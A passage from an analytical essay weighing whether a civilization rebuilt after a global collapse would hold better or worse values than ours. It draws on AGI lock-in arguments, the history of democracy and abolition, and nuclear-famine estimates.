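The post's author answered that little research exists on how much it would matter if an autocracy developed AGI first, and guessed that most of the risk of permanent global totalitarianism involves no major catastrophe. They would not be surprised if the chance of an AI lock-in caused by nuclear war were below 1 in 100 million this century. But even 1 in 100 million would be about seventeen times the post's own figure for extinction over a hundred years. A lock-in might preserve some of the future's value, while extinction would preserve none, but at those odds it would be the smaller concern only if it preserved more than nine-tenths.

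### When a temporary worsening is enough

All these writers need a reason to think the damage would last. Slavery, empires and religious persecution have given way in many places, and one might expect the bad features of a rebuilt world to do so eventually. MacAskill and Guive Assadi discuss this view, which they call persistence skepticism, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. It holds that the effects of everything short of extinction, even world wars and global dictatorships, fade over a long enough history.

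They reply that two developments could stop the washing out. One is AGI that enforces a constitution or set of laws. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places, and check its present goals against the original version. The other is space settlement. The distances between stars are so great that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. If so, the first groups to arrive could keep their shares indefinitely, along with their values and forms of government.

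A short period of bad government can therefore matter a great deal if it comes just before one of these developments. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator secures power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and reaches AGI before they end, which makes the dictatorship permanent. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A worldwide collapse would postpone lock-in, perhaps by centuries, but a rebuilt civilization that developed AGI would face the same risk under whatever rulers it had by then.

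In a reply to OscarD, David Denkenberger argues that even if democracy and good values would eventually return after a collapse, AI could lock in worse values before then. He adds that the world might also be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, and that a totalitarian government could make itself permanent.

The expected loss from building AGI too early depends on the chance that it arrives before values have recovered (p), the chance that it then makes the worse values permanent (q), and the share of the future's value that this would destroy (d). If nothing else differs between the two futures, r is 1 − p × q × d. With p and q both at 0.5 and d at 0.4, r is 0.9. If all three are 0.8, r is about 0.49, so the collapse loses roughly half the future's value, even though values would have recovered fully if people had waited longer to build AGI.

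Disagreement about any of the three can change the result. The value of p depends on whether technology or values recover faster, and Beckstead saw no clear reason to expect that a disaster would slow technology more than social progress. As for q, builders could give AI a self-correcting way of reasoning about morality instead of their own moral opinions. But MacAskill expects that even today's companies will prefer models that make predictable moral judgments and stick with the status quo, and the rulers of a harsher society would have even less reason to build a machine that might conclude they were wrong.

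The loss d need not be total either. Forethought points out that groups might divide up space roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. Suppose that groups with good values would have controlled 60% of space without a collapse, but control only 45% because the rebuilt world reached settlement too early. If the other groups produce nothing of value, and nothing actively bad, the future is worth three-quarters of what it would have been. The shares would stay the same even if every society adopted good values a century later.

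## The view that it would be better placed, or that nobody can tell

The formula 1 − p × q × d can never put r above 1 because it includes only the harm from a collapse. A collapse might also improve some things, and there is a lot of room for improvement if our own prospects are poor. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. If he is right, a rebuilt civilization that managed 15% would have an r of at least 1.5, leaving aside the chance that either world dies out. MacAskill himself expects a collapse to make things worse, but anyone who shares his low opinion of our present course has some reason to wonder whether a rebuilt civilization would do better.

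The arguments that a rebuilt civilization would be better placed than ours mostly come from people who don't accept them. Beckstead's GiveWell post lists three that he had heard in conversation, and Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists several more as "silver linings". The closest to a defender is Sören Mindermann, who pressed Beckstead in the comments. A committed advocate might make a stronger case.

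### Learning from the disaster

People who had lived through a nuclear war or an engineered plague would have good reason to fear dangerous technology, and they might guard against the next disaster far better than we do.

Beckstead doubts this because he thinks people learn narrow lessons. People constantly cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for better defences against pandemics, but it did much less to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. A nuclear war might likewise make people terrified of nuclear weapons but no wiser about AI. He also thinks a disaster would be an extremely harmful way to become better prepared for a worse disaster of the same type. That is a reason not to want a disaster, but it doesn't show that the survivors would be less careful.

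Narrow lessons could be enough in some cases. In the war OscarD describes, one country attacks because it is losing a race to build AI, so survivors who knew this would be warned about the right technology. It is harder to guess what they would conclude. Some might decide that nobody should race to build AI again, and others that their side should have moved faster. OscarD expects the warning effect to be small and thinks it could even be negative, because countries might be more suspicious and combative after the recovery than before the war.

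MacAskill calls the warning-shot effect "real but also limited". He points out that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19. He thinks things are worse in some ways, because pandemics have become more political and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. He wrote that in August 2025, and what has happened since mostly supports him.

Governments responded to COVID-19, but the main treaty it prompted is still not in force almost seven years after the virus appeared. The WHO, the United Nations' health agency, describes the Pandemic Agreement that its member states adopted in May 2025 as the first of its kind and legally binding. But the countries had put off one of the hardest parts, which was deciding how to share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and who will get the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to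 Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), eight rounds of talks from July 2025 onwards failed to settle this. A ninth round ended in November 2026 with some progress, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they have settled these rules, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains.

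The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to check how ready the world is for health emergencies, concluded that "the world is not safer from pandemics". GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) says that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorer countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. Development aid has fallen to levels not seen since 2009. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*, a press account of the same findings, adds that COVID-19 raised emergency funding for a while, but that governments tend to spend straight after a crisis and cut back once the public has forgotten it.

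Politicians seem to have lost interest quickly. *Analysing the engagement with pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, a study of English-language party manifestos from 2024, found 33 that did not mention preparedness. The paper describes this neglect as surprising so soon after such a large disaster, and suggests that tired voters prefer optimistic stories. Just before a United Nations meeting on pandemics, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that many world leaders still had little interest in preparing.

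The board's conclusion that the world is "not safer" combines how well prepared countries are with how much danger they face. GPMB says that new initiatives have improved some aspects of preparedness, but political division, ecological damage and more travel have offset the gains. Business Standard reports that the WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015. So the warning may have done more good than the conclusion implies, and nobody can observe how badly prepared the world would be if COVID-19 had never happened.

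COVID-19 also killed well under 1% of humanity, and a disaster that killed most people would surely make a deeper impression. But it would do more harm as well, including to the trust in one another that people need to act on what they learned. The board found that both Ebola and COVID-19 damaged trust in government, civil liberties and democratic norms, and that the resulting polarization outlasted the emergencies.

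Time is probably the bigger problem for the warning-shot argument. If rebuilding takes two hundred years, people would have to remember the warning for about eight generations before anyone could build the technology, whereas the extra money for pandemics lasted a few years. A taboo might last longer than funding, since religious food laws have lasted for thousands of years. But a society with a taboo against computers might ban harmless machines for centuries and then meet a neighbour that has no such taboo.

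### Cooperation after a shared disaster

Mindermann objected that the 1918 influenza was a poor test of Beckstead's claim, because it did not result from countries failing to coordinate. He thought other global dangers probably do depend on coordination, so a disaster caused by a lack of it might "inoculate" society against similar failures later. Beckstead replied that he expected this lesson to be narrow too. Failures of coordination have probably played a major part in many terrible wars, but those wars don't seem to have made countries much better at dealing with climate change.

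The founding of the United Nations after 1945 is the obvious example for Mindermann's view. Tomasik mentions it, along with the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which researchers ended the hostility between two groups at a summer camp by giving them problems they could solve only together. If humanity treated catastrophes as a common enemy, the effort to prevent them might build institutions that later helped with AI. Tomasik calls this idea extremely speculative, and since he expects wars to lead to more wars, he thinks real inoculation is the exception.

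The record after the two world wars is mixed. The first led to the League of Nations, which did not prevent the second. The second led to the United Nations, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since, but nuclear weapons may be as much of the reason. A collapse would also be a much less promising start than 1945, when delegates could sign a charter because they had governments to sign for. The states that eventually regained industry might share no institutions and might blame each other's ancestors for the war that caused the collapse. A natural disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, would fit the camp experiment better, since no human group would have caused it.

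A rebuilt world might instead solve its coordination problems by having one ruler. Tomasik notes a minority view that more authoritarian government could improve the future in this way and by enforcing safeguards. MacAskill's model, in which the value of the future is the product of several separate challenges, gives this view some support. Suppose there are five challenges, and performance on each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the five results are independent, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If one ruler handles all five and does equally well on each, the expected value is 1/6, or about 0.17, although the average performance on each challenge is unchanged. The gain comes from a few excellent rulers, since only about 13% of rulers would produce a future worth more than half the maximum.

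MacAskill finds the result intriguing but would treat it cautiously because centralized power has a terrible record, and he doesn't apply it to collapse. The result would favour a restart only if a rebuilt world were more likely than ours to come under a single government. The people who seize power after a collapse might also be worse than average. If they did about 28% worse on every challenge, the advantage would disappear.

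### More time before advanced AI

The argument from delay is that a catastrophe would set industry back a long way but set scientific and moral understanding back less, so civilization would be more mature by the time it reached advanced AI. Such an uneven setback is plausible because factories need power, spare parts and a large population, while a modest library can preserve a good deal of physics, law and moral philosophy.

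Suppose survivors need 200 years to regain today's technology but only 50 to regain today's moral and political maturity. If they keep improving at the old pace for the other 150 years, they will meet advanced AI with 150 more years of maturity than we will have. If regaining maturity takes 250 years instead, they will meet it 50 years before they reach today's level. The argument depends on maturity recovering faster than technology and on people continuing to mature while they are still poor.

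Beckstead replied that it is very hard to prepare for something like advanced AI decades ahead, because nobody knows what work the technology will require or which parts other people will neglect. He guessed that much of the preparation gets easier as the technology comes closer. If so, most of those 150 years would add little technical preparation, because the productive period is the last stretch before AI arrives, which a civilization that never collapsed also gets. He thought the character of the people and institutions in charge would matter whatever happened, and that a disaster was more likely to make them worse than the extra time was to improve them.

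Mindermann pointed out that the extra time might improve people and institutions, citing Pinker's account of the long decline in violence. He added that someone who expects society to be unready when AI arrives might even see a disaster as the only route to a good outcome. In the best case, it could give society a few hundred more years, with as much social progress as in the last few hundred. He called the assumption about unreadiness debatable and the hope of so much progress fairly optimistic.

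Beckstead accepted that a delay could give people and institutions more time to improve. But he doubted that a disaster would slow technology more than social progress, since it might damage whatever drives both.

Mindermann's point is good, and Beckstead answered it with a guess about relative speeds, for which he gave no evidence. The long history of farming societies gives some evidence for that guess. If time alone made societies mature, the thousands of years before industry should have produced much more democracy and religious tolerance than they did. On Beckstead's account, most of that progress came in the same few centuries as the rapid growth of science and technology. Survivors would start with modern ideas that early farmers lacked, so the comparison is unfair to the survivors. It still suggests that societies would mature much less in two centuries of poverty than they did in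 the last two.

Tomasik thinks the net effect of delaying technology is very unclear. Slower technology might give people longer to reflect on its risks. But faster technology brings prosperity, which lets more people think about such questions, and it may bring less social hostility and better ways to monitor dangerous inventions. He also expects that something like the Cold War would speed up AGI, much as the space race brought a surge in scientific education. A rebuilt world split into hostile blocs might reach AGI late but rush the last stage of developing it.

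### If modern civilization does net harm

Beckstead disagreed with those who see modern progress as a change for the worse. He argued that it has been firmly positive on balance, and that many of its faults could be fixed with far less harm than a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people would cause.

Another difficulty for his critics is that much of the harm they have in mind comes from industry, and recovery means that industry comes back. A rebuilt civilization would presumably burn fuel, pack animals into sheds and crowd out small cultures, as ours has. The complaint about modernity therefore supports a different claim, that a world that never rebuilt would be better. For r to exceed 1, the new society would have to regain industry without some of its worst practices. People who had done without factory farms for two centuries might not bring them back, but nobody in this discussion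 has given a reason to expect that.

Tomasik suggests that governments after a collapse might be more democratic. Some political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which countries with a lot of oil and minerals tend to become more authoritarian. Survivors would have less of both, because we have already used up the deposits that were easiest to reach. The evidence for the curse is hotly disputed. Some studies find that authoritarian governments exploit their resources faster, which would mean the causation runs the other way, and others find that resources are a blessing.

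Colin Rust, another commenter on the GiveWell post, noted that historians usually describe the Black Death as having helped the peasants who survived it in Western Europe. Land was plentiful, wages rose, and serfdom all but disappeared in England and much of the West. Some of the gains were temporary, though, since hunger returned as the population grew. In much of Eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries, so a shortage of labour did not reliably free the labourers. Beckstead set the case aside because the plague came before modern progress began. That seems right, but by the same reasoning his side can't use the Middle Ages as evidence of harm.

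None of these writers proposes that anyone should allow a catastrophe. Tomasik gives the fullest reasons, which he means to hold even if the calculation favoured disaster. Many other people care deeply about preventing short-term harm, and he thinks that working against them so dramatically would be inefficient, as well as unwise by any reasonable rule for getting along in society. He thinks that someone who wants a better long-term future should look for improvements that other people can also support. He would still oppose catastrophes wherever that took very little effort or money, and he doubts that they would be the best way to improve the future. Anyone persuaded by the argument from delay can also argue for building AI more slowly, which kills nobody and doesn't risk a collapse that ends in extinction.

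### Whether anyone can tell

OscarD wrote his essay because he thought that Beckstead and MacAskill had been too quick to expect a worse restart. He concludes that a rebuilt civilization is quite likely to keep or recover democracy, but that we should be "quite unsure" whether its values and institutions would be better or worse than ours. He puts more weight on this uncertainty than on the likelihood of democracy.

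He reaches this by taking their arguments one at a time. He thinks a nuclear war probably would not hit democracies hardest, because the places most likely to survive it are unusually democratic. He partly accepts the argument that democracy is rare in history, so he expects a rebuilt world to be somewhat less democratic than today's, on average. His verdict on values in general is "mixed", and he expects them to be about as good as ours, after some slippage. His evidence is thin, as he admits in places. He relied on language models to identify the regions a nuclear winter would affect least and to compile his list of past civilizations.

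Apart from the point about where survivors would be, these verdicts lean slightly towards a worse restart, so they are less evenly balanced than OscarD's conclusion. That lean is compatible with being unsure of the direction. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.2 can't say whether a restart would be worse or better, yet their expected r is 0.9. For uncertainty to give an expected r of exactly 1, the possible gains and losses would have to balance, and OscarD does not argue that they do.

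OscarD may also overstate how confident his opponents are. MacAskill writes that democracy "seems" fragile to him and that he "would expect" a less trusting culture. Beckstead calls the chance of an incomplete recovery highly uncertain. All three probably believe that a restart would be a little worse on average and that they could easily be wrong. They still disagree about how far to rely on such a weak expectation when choosing what to work on. OscarD proposes putting moral writing into libraries built to survive a disaster, which could help whether or not values would otherwise have recovered.

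Answers to Aldred's forum question varied widely. He asked people to imagine 100 worlds like ours that collapse and then regain their technology, and to say how many would end up with worse, similar or better values. One respondent said 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better, and another said 69, 30 and 1. A third gave no numbers but expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died, though they worried about a collapse of norms that might be permanent. One reader thought the first respondent's 50 was too pessimistic, but admitted to not having thought much about it and said the answer depended a lot on what the collapse looked like. These are guesses by a few forum users, not a survey of experts, and have no model or data behind them.

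Even if one of these guesses were exactly right, it would not determine r, because Aldred asked how many worlds would be better or worse, not by how much. Suppose that a worse restart leads to a future half as good as ours would have been, and a better one to a future 1.5 times as good. Then r is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.90 on the first respondent's numbers and about 0.66 on the second's. If a better restart led to a future twice as good as ours instead, the first respondent's r would rise to 1.05, with no change in their guess.

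## Whether today's values and institutions are unusually good

How likely a rebuilt civilization is to be worse than ours depends heavily on how lucky we have been. People who fear a worse restart usually think modern values owe much to chance. MacAskill, for example, says a "reroll of history" would probably leave the world less democratic than it is.

### The reroll argument

The same reasoning applies to values in general, as well as to democracy. If our values would rank near the top among a thousand reruns of history from 1700, a new run will probably produce worse ones, just as a student who came first partly through lucky guesses will probably do worse on the next test. If ours would rank near the middle, a new run is about as likely to produce better values as worse ones, so a collapse would not make values worse on average.

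The size of the loss depends on how much survivors remember. Suppose we could score a society's values from 0 to 100, and that ours score 70 and the average rerun scores 40. If survivors kept nothing of the old world, a rebuilt civilization would score 40 on average. If inherited ideas determined half of the outcome and a fresh run determined the other half, it would score 55 on average, and if inherited ideas determined nine-tenths, it would score 67. The expected loss is the gap between our score and the average rerun's, multiplied by the share of the outcome that inherited ideas do not determine.

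A rebuilt civilization might even end up with better values than ours, because it could inherit our moral ideas. Suppose our values are typical of what history produces in the three thousand years after 1000 BC, and that values tend to improve with time. Survivors would then start with much better values than people had in 1000 BC, and might go further than we have. But this requires steady improvement, and a collapse mild enough to leave people with schools and books. If literacy disappeared, the restart would be much closer to repeating history from 1000 BC.

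There is also reason to distrust our high opinion of our own values, because people learn their values from the society they grow up in, so most will think that society's values better than others. OscarD remarks that the Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow an image from Douglas Hofstadter in which friends on a beach watch the sun set over the sea. Each sees a line of light pointing straight at them, and one feels lucky to be standing in exactly the right place.

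A Roman senator could have concluded from the reroll argument that a restart would be worse, because most reruns would have lacked Roman virtues. If every culture would reach that conclusion about itself, our reaching it is poor evidence that our values are better than most. The argument may still be enough for someone who thinks morality is only a matter of what people care about, since by our standards a restart would lose something. Someone who believes in moral truths needs evidence that does not come from modern opinion.

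The history of slavery provides some evidence that moral progress is real. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that enslaved people did whatever they could, alone and together, to get free. They did so whatever their masters believed, so the judgment that slavery is wrong is not just a modern taste. OscarD thinks the case for moral progress is strong enough to outweigh the suspicion that we are flattering ourselves.

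The case is less clear for some other modern practices. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several changes that a utilitarian might count as moral decline, though they call all their examples disputable. Imprisonment rates have risen hugely, for example, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. We might treat one another unusually well and animals unusually badly, in which case a rebuilt civilization could be worse than ours for people but better for animals.

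OscarD raises a further difficulty, though he is unsure whether the argument works. People in a world without democracy would probably not think to ask how often history produces it, so our asking may be a sign that our history is unusually democratic.

Suppose one guess is that nine reruns in ten produce democracy, and another is that only one in ten does. If we picked a run at random and found democracy in it, the evidence would favour the higher guess by nine to one. But if only people in democratic worlds ask the question, they will find democracy around them whichever guess is right, so our own case is not evidence for either guess. This argument removes a reason to think democracy is common without giving a reason to think it is rare, so it supports less than OscarD's version suggests.

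Some philosophers would dispute even that, because they hold that we should favour theories on which more people in our position exist. If democracy is common, nine times as many worlds contain people asking about it, which restores the nine-to-one ratio. People in an undemocratic world could also ask a similar question about their own institutions. For example, the subjects of a long-lived empire might ask how often history produces an emperor and conclude that they had been very fortunate.

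We have only one history, so we can't measure how it compares with the other ways history could have gone. We can count how often a value or institution arose independently in different places, or examine how it came about and judge how easily events could have turned out differently. The first method works better for democracy and the second for the end of slavery.

### How often democracy has arisen

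OscarD had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, list 74 major civilizations and score each for how democratic it was and how connected it was to an earlier democracy. He then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. On this count, democracy arose independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of north-eastern North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico that held out against the Aztecs.

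He concludes that democracy rarely emerges, though perhaps less rarely than he had expected. If more than a few dozen independent societies existed after a collapse, he would expect at least one to develop some democratic elements. His estimate roughly fits the rate of four in 74, or about 5%. If each separate society had that chance, the probability that at least one did so would be about 86% with 36 societies and about 49% with 12. The real rate might be somewhat higher, because a civilization that inherited democracy from another never had the chance to invent it.

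He calls the count weak evidence because it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient state was or whether it owed anything to its neighbours, and he does not know what statistical analysis the list could reasonably support. "Some democratic elements" is also a low bar. Athens did not let women, slaves or resident foreigners vote, and a rebuilt world with one state like Athens might be much less democratic than ours. The list also consists mostly of pre-industrial societies, so it cannot show what industrial ones tend to do. OscarD allows that democracy might plausibly have arisen around the time of industrialization even without ancient examples to copy.

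### Whether democracy and industry go together

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether countries become democratic as they grow rich. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that growing richer did not make dictatorships much more likely to become democracies, but that rich democracies very rarely fell. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and the link between income and democracy disappeared. The paper suggested that events centuries ago had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) used data going back to the 19th century and found that development did make dictatorships more likely to become democratic, especially in that earlier period.

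A rebuilt world might resemble the 19th century more than the 1970s, which makes Boix and Stokes's finding encouraging. But Przeworski and Limongi's result suggests that democracies would be most likely to fail early in the rebuilding, while they were still poor. South Korea and Taiwan industrialized under authoritarian governments and became democracies afterwards. A rebuilt civilization might do the same, provided it became democratic before it developed advanced AI.

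Democracy might also return because democracies grow richer faster than other societies. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. That is a large gain, but it may not decide which surviving society comes to dominate a continent, because a dictatorship with twice the population, or with better land and a working dam, would still have the larger economy. The paper's data also come from a period when poor democracies could trade with rich ones and borrow from them, which no society could do early in a recovery.

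*Democratic Resilience*, a post in a running literature review on societal collapse, reports that more participatory societies have tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. Those societies had neighbours that survived, so the finding may not apply to a worldwide collapse. However, modern democracy began in a world with almost no democracies, so it does not need democratic neighbours to start.

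China is the obvious problem for the view that industry brings democracy. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik writes that the contrast with Western democracies is not absolute, because China's rulers defer somewhat to popular pressure and Western democracies give wealthy elites too much influence. China also industrialized partly by selling to richer countries and adopting technology they had already developed. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's exception for "extractive" governments that are catching up, and survivors of a collapse would be catching up too.

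### How democratic the world is now

The reroll argument compares a rebuilt world with ours, and ours has become less democratic. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 26% of the world's people lived in democracies at the end of 2025, down from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also hold the government in check and protect civil liberties. The V-Dem Institute, which publishes the report, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts for its ratings. On its main index, the level of democracy for the average person has fallen back to where it was in 1978. The institute no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, although US elections remain largely unaffected so far.

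Estimates of how far democracy has declined depend heavily on how one counts. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, estimates that 3.9 billion people had democratic rights in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. It counts India's 1.4 billion people among those who lost these rights, so the judgment about that one country probably accounts for most of the drop. When Nord and colleagues weight all countries equally, the level of democracy is only 10% below its 2012 peak, and 87 of 179 countries are still democracies. When they weight countries by the size of their economies, the level is more than 36% below its 2000 peak and the lowest in over 50 years.

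The economic measure is probably the most relevant to a future AI transition, since rich countries are the most likely to build advanced AI. Its decline is also evidence against the idea that growth brings democracy, because the world became much richer over the same 25 years. Part of the decline occurred because China's very low score was weighted more heavily as its economy grew.

On these figures, a collapse today could destroy less democracy than one in 2005. A rebuilt world in which a quarter of people lived in democracies would match the world of 2025 but fall far short of 2005. Today's share may still be higher than most reruns of history would produce, as MacAskill thinks, because for most of history almost nobody could vote for their rulers. But the share has halved in twenty years without any collapse, so it is not a very stable baseline for judging a recovery. The decline also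 suggests that democracy is easier to lose than its supporters had thought, which worsens the outlook with or without a collapse.

### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Democracy arose several times, but the movement to abolish slavery altogether seems to have begun only once, in the English-speaking world of the late 18th century. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill drew heavily on Brown's research and used this example to argue that moral values depend on chance far more than people assume. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, said that reviewers had disputed this claim about as often as anything in the book.

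Brown admits that nobody can prove what would have happened without an antislavery movement, but he thinks the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely" given how the world stood in the 18th. Slavery is as old as recorded history, and the Atlantic trade was very profitable. People had long felt uneasy about slavery, since otherwise Greek and Roman writers would have had little reason to defend it. But earlier critics objected to particular practices, as when the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered. Before the 18th century, no organized movement held that slavery was wrong everywhere and should end.

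Abolition in Britain depended on several developments. English law had no slave code, and in 1772 the judgment in the Somerset case denied slaveholders the power to ship enslaved people out of the country. During the quarrel with the American colonies, Britons could use slavery as a political weapon by presenting themselves as a freer people than the slaveholding Americans. After Britain lost the war, some of its elite began to ask what was wrong with the empire. The Revolution 250 Podcast episode *Moral Capital*, about Brown's book of that name, summarizes his argument that abolition was one way for Britons to restore their moral standing.

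Brown was determined not to write a history of heroes, but came to think that the campaigner Thomas Clarkson was also essential. Clarkson was the first to think there should be a national public movement against the British slave trade, and he worked at almost nothing else until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The ministry that passed the ban lasted about a year and had come to power for other reasons. Parliament voted to free the slaves in 1833, soon after electoral reform brought in members more open to the abolitionists, and it compensated the slaveholders.

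The main alternative explanation for abolition is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery helped finance British industry, and that the new industrialists then ended it because they no longer needed it. Economic historians later checked the figures, and many now think British slavery would have thrived through the 19th century if Parliament had left it alone. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid, and he sees no reason it could not have lasted into the early 20th century.

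This is strong evidence against the idea that slavery would have ended because it was inefficient, but weaker evidence against the idea that industry changed society in ways that turned people against slavery. Wiblin objected that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if abolition and the Industrial Revolution had begun in the same country at about the same time but were unconnected, and Brown agreed that historians have not settled the matter. But when Wiblin suggested that people's values change as their countries become richer and better educated, Brown gave the idea no weight. The wealthiest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome.

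Brown did sketch the economic argument he would make if he had to. Growth enlarged a middle class that had enough money to take part in politics but not enough to own slaves, and that resented those who did. As its members gained the vote, slaveholders lost their protection. He thinks this is too crude to explain much, and he points out that the early United States was a slaveholding republic. Yet his account of 1833 depends on wider voting rights, so someone who expects industry to widen the franchise can find more reason for optimism in it than he does.

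The spread of abolition around the world doesn't settle the question either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many countries ended slavery under British pressure, so their decisions were not independent. The clearest independent case is Haiti, where enslaved people began a revolution in 1791 and freed themselves.

Brown thinks the unlikely step was the start of a movement against slavery. Once a movement existed, laws against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because every generation kept arguing about the issue. Survivors of a collapse would already be past that step, since they would know that a campaign against slavery was possible and had once succeeded. Imagining history simply rerun from 1700 therefore probably exaggerates the danger that slavery would become normal again.

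But survivors might lack another of the conditions that Brown describes. Most Britons could sign a petition against slavery and give up almost nothing, because the plantations were overseas. In a world short of fuel and machines, the forced labour would be on their neighbours' farms or their own. Brown also argues that ideals were not enough in Britain and that abolition had to seem useful to powerful people. A warlord who needed a harvest might use forced labour even if he knew that his great-grandparents had thought slavery wrong.

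### Whether values follow energy

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three possible explanations for the spread of liberal values. They were asking whether moral progress would continue after AGI, but each explanation also has implications for a rebuilt civilization. The first is that one big wave of change happened to go in a liberal direction, in which case a rebuilt civilization might go another way. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The second is that industrial economies favour liberal societies, in which case liberal values should return with industry. The third is that countries conform mainly to avoid war and make trade easier, in which case a rebuilt world might converge too, but probably on whatever values its strongest states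 held.

The historian Ian Morris develops the economic explanation much further in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He argues that the way people get their energy strictly limits which societies can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards certain values. Most people in the 10,000 years before the 19th century thought that inequality and violence could be good, and democracy and equality between the sexes bad. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, most farming societies considered slavery natural and expected commoners to obey their kings, while most hunter-gatherers put down men who tried to set themselves above the group.

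Pitetti (2017), in the book review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, explains how this is supposed to work. Farming communities with farming values were more likely to survive than those with other values, so over time nearly all farming societies came to share them. In Morris's words, "each age gets the thought it needs". Nobody has to choose the new values for their usefulness, because communities with less useful values are less likely to survive.

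The theory predicts that survivors of a collapse who went back to farming with hand tools and animals would tend to return to kings, slavery and obedient wives, even if they began with the democratic values of present-day Australians. When their descendants regained industry, their values would turn back towards equality and away from violence. Since nobody can train large AI systems without an industrial economy, the people who built them would have something like modern values. The relative value of the rebuilt future, r, would then be close to 1 as far as values are concerned, and the reroll argument would be much weaker.

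The theory has much better support for farmers than for industrial societies. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, and kings and slaves appeared in many of those places. Industrialization began independently only once, and its values spread along with the power and ideas of the countries that industrialized first. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day China all used fossil fuels on a huge scale without becoming liberal. Morris can reply that the first two lost to more open rivals, but China has not, and Nord and colleagues' figures show that most people in today's fossil-fuel world live under autocracies. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China and one of four critics who reply in Morris's book, questions how well anyone can measure the values of the past.

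Morris and Brown can both be right if the selection of values is slow. Industry might eventually have ended slavery even if slavery had lasted more than a century after the first steam-powered factories, which Brown thinks was possible. That delay would matter mainly if a rebuilt world, by copying old designs, reached advanced AI before its values had caught up.

Morris also expects the present revolution in energy capture to make our most cherished values useless "at some point fairly soon". If he is right, our civilization would lose those values even without a collapse, so a collapse would destroy less than it seems to.

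## Who would survive, and what hardship does to trust and government

Survivors can pass on only the values they hold, so it matters who survives. Death rates in a nuclear war would vary widely between countries, because only some would be bombed and the famine that followed would be far worse in some climates. The hardship might also change how much survivors trusted strangers and what kind of government they would accept.

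### Where there would still be food

In the largest nuclear war that researchers have modelled in detail, hunger kills many more people than the bombs do. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) fed climate simulations of six wars into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, once people had eaten their stores. In the worst case, 4,400 warheads hit seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The bombs kill about 360 million people, and by the end of the second year about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study have no food.

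That is about four-fifths of humanity, so even this war falls short of Aldred's 90% unless disease, cold and fighting kill many more. The researchers assumed that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, which probably pushes the estimate up. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which pushes it down. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* models the same amount of soot and reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

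Scientists also disagree about the soot. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Reisner and colleagues expect burning cities to produce and spread much less of it, with milder effects. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, finds the greatest uncertainty in how the fires would burn and how people would respond. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Researchers still use Xia's figures, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites their full range, from 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food, depending on the war and on how people adapt.

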